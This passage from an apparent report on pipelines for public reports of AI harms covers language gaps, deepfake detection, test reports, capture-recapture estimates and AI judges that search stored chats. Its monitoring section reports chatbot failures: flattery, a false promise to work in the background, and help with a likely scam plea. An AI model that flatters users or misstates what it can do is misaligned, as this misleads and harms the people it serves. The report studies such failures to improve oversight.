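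The same paper describes *retrieval bias*, in which the software keeps suggesting certain popular or vaguely worded fact-checks for unrelated posts. In a pipeline for AI reports, a large English case could attract unrelated reports in the same way. For example, if the software adds a Telugu report about a chatbot's pesticide advice to a well-known case about paracetamol doses, the operator sees an old case grow slightly and misses a new danger. A speaker of the report's language should confirm any merge between languages until the operator has measured how often such merges are wrong.

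Social media companies have had these problems for longer. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, spent 18 months studying content moderation in the Maghrebi dialects of Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. These are all *low-resource* languages, meaning there is little text for training software. CDT (2025) interviewed moderators, company staff and activists, among others, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Tech Policy Press' *Lost in Translation* summarises the Tamil part, which included 147 of these users in India and Sri Lanka. Frequent users can describe how moderation fails them, but surveying only them misses people who gave up on the platforms or never managed to use them.

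*Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that collecting more text won't be enough. Developers built the standard methods around English, and those methods work poorly on languages that combine many units of meaning in one word and on messages that mix languages. The paper also blames companies for keeping user data to themselves and investing little in markets with low revenue.

Software can misidentify the language of mixed-language messages before any sorting begins. The 2021 Indian data included Hindi written in Latin letters. A program identified the language of each message, but random checks found mistakes where its confidence was below 90%. A language expert then reviewed the low-confidence messages, and the researchers corrected 36 of them. In a reporting pipeline, a mistake like this could send a report to someone who can't read it.

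### Detectors and the recordings people actually send

The human rights group WITNESS, whose response force passes suspected deepfakes to outside experts, has the best regional account of how AI detection tools fail. Of the cases it analysed, 30% came from partners in Africa, 28% from Asia, 28% from Europe and 14% from Latin America. More than half of the world's population lives in Asia, so the equal shares for Asia and Europe probably reflect where WITNESS has partners, and can't be used to tell where deepfakes are most common.

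Some of the most advanced tools gave no reliable result in 36% of the cases. Almost two thirds of all cases were audio recordings, and many files had passed through messaging apps or social media, which compress them. Compression discards fine detail that a detector may need to recognise AI-generated sound or images. In one Nigerian case, forensic experts couldn't reach a conclusion about a leaked conversation between public figures because the recording was poor and heavily compressed, with music in the background.

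WITNESS also found that the tools perform poorly on non-dominant languages and on public figures from outside the countries that dominate the training data. A detector trained on little speech in a language may mistake its ordinary sounds for signs of manipulation, or miss real signs. Sources of error can also combine. In a case involving a video of a former president of Ghana, the experts warned that compression and darker skin together could lead the tools to a wrong answer.

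Access to better detection tools is uneven too. Free public detectors gave conflicting results for an image that supposedly showed Mexico's then president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, with the drug trafficker known as El Chapo. More advanced tools settled the question, but local journalists and charities rarely have them.

WITNESS turned this experience into TRIED, a framework for judging detection tools on six points:

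- how they perform on the files people really receive
- whether they explain their results and limits
- whether the intended users can afford and operate them
- whether the training data represent different people and languages
- whether someone keeps them up to date
- how well they fit with other ways of checking a file

TRIED works as a checklist, so an operator still has to measure error rates itself. It could collect 50 files with known answers in each main language, send them through the same messaging app its reporters use, and publish the error rate for each language. Reporting failures to the toolmakers also helps. After WITNESS received several noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of its expert teams updated their models to handle background noise.

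### How many moderators can read the language

EU law requires very large platforms to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. According to the 2024 paper *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, X's first report showed more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English, but at most two each for Dutch, Italian and Polish.

Because people post far more in English, *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language. The Media Leader reports that on X, relative to content, Portuguese had 9% of the moderators that English had, and Arabic and Spanish each had 7%. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian but 78 times as many posts.

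YouTube had proportionately more moderators for most of the languages it covered than for English, so low staffing outside English isn't inevitable. But smaller platforms left millions of Europeans without any moderator for their national language. INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, also found very limited capacity for smaller languages when it compared reports from four large companies in early 2025.

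Staff numbers can fall quickly too. The number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, while its users increased, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Better software may have replaced some of them, which would be riskier in languages the software handles poorly.

These figures leave out most of the world's languages. A platform doesn't have to tell the EU how many of its moderators read Swahili or Quechua. Even a figure for Arabic is little evidence that anyone on the team understands Moroccan Arabic. Similarly, a Tamil reader from Chennai may miss a threat that is obvious to someone in Sri Lanka. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which focuses on Africa, attributes much of the neglect to companies that see these markets as marginal to their profits.

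This problem is harder for AI developers than for social networks. A social network usually gains users in a country over several years, so it has time to hire there. A chatbot can converse in dozens of languages on the day it is released, including some that nobody at the company can read. The developer may not know which of these languages people use until the first complaint arrives.

### Countries missing from incident databases

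Public incident databases rely mostly on news stories, which an editor, a volunteer or a search program has to find. This favours languages that the database's staff can read and countries with many journalists. Even the Kansas television story took nearly four years to reach the AI Incident Database, and a report broadcast on a Quechua community radio station would probably never reach it.

A map of incidents by country partly reflects differences in news coverage. Suppose AI systems harm 100,000 people in each of two countries, and the database has one entry for every 1,000 people harmed in the first and one for every 50,000 in the second. The first country will have 100 entries and the second will have two. A policymaker in the second country might conclude that no action is needed, and a developer might use the same map to decide where to test its models.

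Database editors could label countries with few sources as "little data" rather than colouring them as safe. They could also pay a local journalist to search one month's news in a country's main languages and count the incidents the database missed. Data from helplines that deal with intimate images would be a better comparison, because most victims never speak to the press. A helpline can share monthly totals, including how many cases involved AI, without revealing anything about its callers.

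### Weighing the remedies

**Machine translation** is the cheapest remedy, and it works well for sorting and grouping reports. Among documented systems in the single-language part of the 2025 competition, the best one that translated everything into English and the best one that kept the original languages both scored 94%. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found translation particularly effective for low-resource languages, for non-Latin scripts and with smaller models.

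Reviewers may misjudge harm when they rely on a translation. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* showed people objectionable and neutral Mandarin content, either in the original or in English translation. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated material differently from native speakers. A translator might also turn a local expression for suicide into a harmless phrase about sleep. Translation is good enough for choosing a report's queue, but a speaker of the language should read the original before anyone closes a serious case. The developer should also avoid translating with the model that produced the harmful answer, because a model that misinterpreted an expression once may do so again.

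**Messaging apps** remove much of the difficulty of finding and completing a form. According to research cited in the 2021 Indian tipline study, fact-checkers chose WhatsApp to reach rural users because it is simple and almost everyone has it. Voice messages would help people who speak a language but rarely write it, but they take longer to handle. A reviewer can skim a page in seconds but has to listen to most of a three-minute recording, and automatic transcription is likely to be worst in the languages where people need it most. A voice can also identify the reporter, so the operator should delete the recording once a reliable transcript exists, unless the reporter agrees to have it kept.

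**Local partners** can deal with all four gaps because they know how to reach people, speak the language and understand the politics. Meedan has worked with 18 newsrooms that run tiplines in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Spain, the United States and Zambia. On 24 September 2026, shortly before Brazil's elections, WITNESS announced its first regional response force for deepfakes, which brings together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts (WITNESS's *News and Events*). Earlier in the year, the Brazilian fact-checkers Aos Fatos had found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters discussing two presidential candidates, with millions of views between them. Local experts should more easily notice when a supposed voter's accent doesn't fit the street behind him. WITNESS could test this by giving the same files to its Brazilian and international experts and comparing their errors.

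Partners need money to do this work. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* (Van Damme, 2025) describes civil society groups in poorer countries as short of resources and data, and sometimes at risk of political threats. The French helpline e-Enfance needs 60 to 75 minutes per report. At about that rate, a partner handling 100 reports a month would need most of one person's working time. If an operator sends reports to a charity without paying for that person, it moves its backlog to an organisation less able to afford the work.

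Much of the existing capacity depends on a few funders. Meta, which had paid fact-checkers in many countries, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. The American government also cut most of its foreign aid that year, including support for independent media. An AI developer can therefore lose the only Swahili speakers in its reporting system because a social media company or a foreign government changed its priorities. The tipline's number may keep accepting messages after the staff leave, so the operator should send each partner a test report every month and check that a person answers.

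A two- or three-year contract with a fixed monthly fee would give partners enough security to train people. Payment per report would cut a partner's income in quiet months and reward it for sending trivial complaints. Several developers could share the cost, since few of them receive enough reports in any one small language to keep a reviewer busy. Keeping one speaker of a language on duty day and night takes about five people, so 20 languages would need around 100, most of whom would spend their shifts waiting. A shared on-call team could cover the same languages with far fewer people.

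**Reserved review time** protects small languages from surges in large ones. At 4 minutes each, the 2,100 reports from languages A and B take 140 hours to review. Dividing that time in proportion to the number of reports gives B about 7 hours, just enough to read its reports once. Dividing it in proportion to harm gives B 105 hours but leaves most of the reports in A unread. It is better to apply the same time limits to both languages and add a fixed block of perhaps 20 hours for B, which the operator keeps even when reports in A surge. Reviewers can use the extra time to reread closed cases, talk to partners and find out why so few people send reports.

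## Testing what the pipeline misses

An operator can't tell from the number of reports whether its pipeline is working. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people in January and 10% of them report it. In June it harms 2,000, but word has spread that nobody replies, and only 4% report it. The monthly count has fallen from 100 to 80, even though twice as many people were harmed.

Something similar may have happened at Meta after it cut back moderation. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study in which user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. If those reports covered the same content as the fourfold increase, the number of reports per hateful comment fell by about 70%. The match is unlikely to be exact, because the study counted hate speech in its own sample of comments.

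Checking a random sample of content avoids this problem, but the results can also change for reasons unrelated to harm. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. An operator that changes its labelling rules should relabel an old sample under the new rules.

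### Five measures and how to game them

| Measure | How to game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Time from arrival to first human look, for urgent cases | Open cases without reading them, or label fewer cases urgent | Count unread cases as late, and have someone else relabel a sample |
| Share of cases that lead to a change | Count trivial changes, or reject difficult reports at intake | List the types of change, and include rejected reports in the total |
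| Share of reporters who get an answer | Send everyone an automatic thank-you | Count only answers that state the outcome |
| Share of appealed decisions that staff reverse | Make appeals hard to file, or refuse them all | Publish the number of appeals, and have outsiders decide a sample again |
| Share of fixed failures that come back | Record each return as a new case, or retest only the original prompt | Retest with new wording after every model update |

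Evaluating a pipeline requires more than one metric, because improving one can worsen another. For example, a team that reviews urgent cases faster may make more decisions that it later has to reverse.

X reports to the EU that it moderates content without any automation and that its decisions involve no delay. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) calls this combination implausible, because on almost all platforms shorter delays go with more automation. Many platforms also do poorly at telling people the outcome. KPMG, the accounting firm, compared independent audits of large platforms under the Digital Services Act. In 43% of them, the auditors gave a negative opinion on whether the platform notified people of decisions promptly and explained how to challenge them.

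### Planted reports

A *planted report* is a test message from someone who already knows what should happen to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used this method on X. They generated nude pictures of five fictional women and used facial recognition and image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They then posted the pictures 50 times from ten new accounts, and reported half the posts through X's copyright form and half through its form for non-consensual nudity. X removed the pictures from all 25 posts reported for copyright within 25 hours, but from none of the other 25 in three weeks.

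The average removal time would hide this failure. X took an average of 20.3 hours to remove the pictures it took down, so a company that counted only completed removals could report the same result as fast service.

The 25 removals may represent only about five decisions, because all the copies of one woman's picture disappeared within minutes of each other. In a preliminary test, however, reporting one copy of a picture didn't lead X to remove another, even from the same account. Even if there were only five decisions, five out of five against none out of five would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The two forms also asked for different information, so the audit compares the full procedures, not the legal grounds alone.

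The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule took effect on 19 May 2026, with possible penalties of $53,088 per violation (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*). Repeating the audit would be an easy way to find out whether X's nudity form now works. The think tank British Future found a similar split on X with racist posts about British politicians. X acted on reports that the posts were illegal under UK law, but not on reports of hate or abuse (IBTimes UK, *X Under Fire After Dozens of Racist N-Word and P-Word Posts*).

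Testers can also report real content, but then people may dispute how it should have been handled. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram in early 2026. Two weeks later, Instagram had removed 19 of them. Meta replied that more than two thirds were gone before the ADL published its findings and that some broke no rules (JNS's *ADL says that Instagram removed just 7% of extremist content it reported*). Both claims can be true because they count removals at different times. Before reporting anything, testers should set the deadline and have an independent expert label the content.

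A comparison group also helps show whether flagging makes a difference. In a study of 754 antisemitic posts, reported by The Jerusalem Post, platforms removed about 19% of the posts that people had formally flagged and 18% of the unflagged posts. Without the second figure, someone could have credited the flags with all the removals. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had chosen at random which posts to flag.

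Regulators can run such tests too. Germany's Federal Network Agency tested platforms' reporting channels before the February 2025 election, according to Das NETTZ (2025), a German network against online hate. In Latvia, researchers from the think tank Providus posed as ordinary users and sent platforms 21 reports. They concluded that the Digital Services Act still doesn't work for user complaints (Re:Baltica, *"No Violations Found." Europe's Digital Safety Law Fails When Users Report Content*).

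An AI developer can find out where reports get lost by planting test reports and tracking them through every stage. It should send them through every channel and in every main language, and include some that resemble Allan Brooks's email to the general support inbox. A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers handle reports correctly. If they correctly handle 18 of 20 planted reports, the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. If they correctly handle 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 94%.

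The operator should never use CSAM in a test case. Planted emergencies can delay help for someone in a real one, so the operator should send only a few, and none during surges in reports. A duty manager needs a list of them so that nobody calls an ambulance for a fictional person. The operator should tell reviewers that a case was a test as soon as they have decided it, and should remove it from the statistics.

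### Capture and recapture

Planted reports can't measure how many harms people never report, but *capture-recapture* can give an estimate. Biologists developed the method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many animals in the next catch are marked.

Suppose users report 400 distinct failures of a chatbot in a quarter. Independent auditors, who haven't seen those reports, find 150 failures, of which 60 are also on the users' list. Users therefore found 60 of the auditors' 150 failures, or 40%. If they found the same share of all failures, the total is 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. In general:

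estimated total = (users' failures × auditors' failures) / failures on both lists = (400 × 150) / 60 = 1,000

| | Auditors found it | Auditors missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reported it | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Users didn't report it | 90 | 510 (estimated) | 600 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The users' recall, meaning the share of distinct failures that at least one user reported, is 40%, and about 510 failures are on neither list. Recall can be much higher than the share of harmed people who reported, because one report puts a failure on the list even if that failure harmed thousands.

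El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested several versions of the method for software defects. A version that corrects for small samples did best in their simulations. It adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 992 failures here. The 95% confidence interval is about 820 to 1,170 failures, so the users' recall is probably between 34% and 49%.

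That interval accounts only for chance variation. The method also assumes that the two lists are *independent*, meaning that a failure's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Suppose the auditors had read the users' reports and would otherwise have missed 30 of the 60 shared failures. Without those reports, they would have found 120 failures, 30 of them shared. The estimate would then be (400 × 120) / 30 = 1,600, and the users' recall would be 25%. *Positive dependence* of this kind makes the estimated total too low and the estimated recall too high.

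Hiding each list from the people who compile the others doesn't fully solve the problem, because obvious failures are easier for everyone to find. Disease registers have the same problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* warns that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make reporting look more complete than it is.

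*Negative dependence* has the opposite effect. If the auditors skip 45 of the shared failures because the developer already knows about them, they list 105 failures, 15 of them shared. The estimated total rises to 2,800, and estimated recall falls to 14%. Missed matches between the lists also inflate the estimated total. If staff match only 48 of the 60 shared failures, the estimate becomes 1,250.

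For AI reports, positive dependence is the more likely error, so an operator should treat 40% as optimistic. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, recommends at least three sources, because a third lets an operator check whether the others are independent. A helpline's records could be the third source.

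Both lists must cover the same model versions, languages and period. Recall for serious failures also needs a separate estimate, since users may report nearly every insult but hardly any bad medical advice. The Indian tipline researchers had a simpler way to measure how much viral content had reached the tipline, because they could compare it with a public collection. No such collection exists for private chats.

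### Searching conversations nobody reported

A developer can also look for failures in the conversations it stores. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI does this with *AI judges*, models that assess other models' answers:

1. The judges read past conversations and look for signs that the user's mood got worse.
2. They consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change.
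3. They describe the problem, quote the evidence and rate its severity from 0 to 7.
4. Software groups similar problems so that researchers can see patterns.

OpenAI has run the judges on millions of conversations in several languages. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. Without instructions on what to look for, the judges also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less warm in tone than GPT-4o but more truthful.

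Some users had complained in the chat, including one whose code from ChatGPT deleted whole rows of a spreadsheet. Another had waited hours because ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do. But Sheahan also mentions failures that users apparently couldn't perceive, and others they had no reason to object to. ChatGPT helped one user polish a plea for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

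Most violations may occur in conversations where the user's mood doesn't get worse. Suppose it worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, 200 in the first group and 900 in the second contain violations, so a search for worsening mood can find at most 18% of them. Such a search is also badly suited to the failure in Brooks's case, because flattery makes people feel better. A developer should therefore have the judges read a random sample of all conversations as well.

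In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used AI models to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The models labeled 63% as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Many users had no chance to react, because most of the conversations were a single question and answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible in this way. Most of these failures were probably poor answers rather than harm, and the researchers left out explicit and adversarial chats. When newer models answered 2,000 of the same prompts, they failed much less often, but most of their failures were still invisible.

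The judges make mistakes too. OpenAI compared the judges' severity ratings with human experts' ratings and found that more capable models did better. But problems were more common in its test set than in ordinary use, so the judges' precision is likely to be lower in practice. People should check a sample of the judges' findings before the developer counts them as failures.

The search also raises a privacy problem, because people may not expect software to examine a private conversation for mistakes long after it ended. OpenAI searches only the conversations of users whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. This respects users' choice, but they may have been thinking of training rather than an investigation when they made it. This limit also makes the sample less representative if people who discuss their health or their marriage are more likely to opt out.

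A search for the model's mistakes can also uncover misuse by users, which Sheahan notes may lead to action against their accounts. Developers could reduce the harm to privacy by removing names before the search, showing staff only the passages they need, and offering a separate setting for safety searches. They should also state in advance which discoveries could affect the user.

### Why monitoring can't replace public reports

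AI judges can read far more conversations than people will ever report, including those where the user was too embarrassed to report a problem or gave up trying. They may soon find more of the failures that are visible in the text than users do. But they see only the conversation. A man may thank the chatbot for its advice about cough syrup and later end up in hospital. Only he, his family or his doctor can connect the advice to the hospital stay.

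The person harmed may also be someone other than the user. A user who makes a fake nude of a classmate is satisfied with the result, and the classmate isn't in the chat. Civitai, a site where people share image models and commission pictures, puts a notice on some requests for images of real people, with a way for the person depicted to ask for removal (*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, 2026). That person can use it only if they find the page.

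The developer can't search conversations with downloaded models or with services built on other companies' models. In May 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission warned 12 "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes (JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026)). Large developers that monitor their own models wouldn't see what happens on such sites unless the sites use those models.

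Public reports can also improve the monitoring. A developer can run its judges on every conversation that users have reported and reviewers have confirmed, to learn what share the judges would have caught. The conversations they miss show where the judges need work.

### What to publish

Developers' transparency reports mostly count what companies do to users. Anthropic's page (2026), updated in July, lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of the year. It also lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC, though the three categories given for them add up to only 14,825. The page has no figure for reports from the public about harmful answers, or for how many of those led to a change.

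The appeal figures show why outsiders need more detail. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversals. Reversals later rose from about 3% of appeals to nearly 11%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake or become better at correcting its mistakes. Appeals fell from 5% of bans to 3.5%, which could mean that fewer people felt wronged or that more banned accounts belonged to spammers who didn't bother to appeal.

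Anthropic also publishes an *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers only some features of Claude.ai and explains that the EU's template doesn't always suit such a service. The template still includes useful measures, such as the number of user notices, the action taken and the time it took (Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*). Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* proposes a similar list for image removals and adds the number of different people affected and the number of removals later reversed.

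An operator of an AI reporting pipeline should publish at least the following:

- **Volume:** reports, cases and different reporters, by language, channel and type of harm, with any change in the counting rules.
- **Speed:** the share of urgent cases that a person looked at within one hour, four hours and a day, including those still unread.
- **Results:** how many cases staff confirmed, rejected, couldn't reproduce, fixed and had to reopen.
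- **Answers and appeals:** how many reporters learned the outcome, how many appealed and how many decisions staff reversed.
- **Tests:** the number of planted reports sent and handled correctly, and the three counts behind any capture-recapture estimate, so that others can recalculate it.
- **Searches:** how many unreported conversations software examined, how many people read, and how many accounts lost access as a result.

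Categories that contain only a few cases can identify people, so the operator should combine them. It should not leave out whole languages for this reason.

Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. Researchers caught some of X's errors because its entries in the EU's database contradicted its own transparency reports. An AI developer could give every report a random reference number and publish each number with the date the report arrived, the date a person first looked at it and its current status, but nothing about its content. A charity that had sent 20 test reports could then look for all 20. If two were missing, or were listed as seen by a person but had received no sensible reply, the charity would have good reason to doubt the totals.
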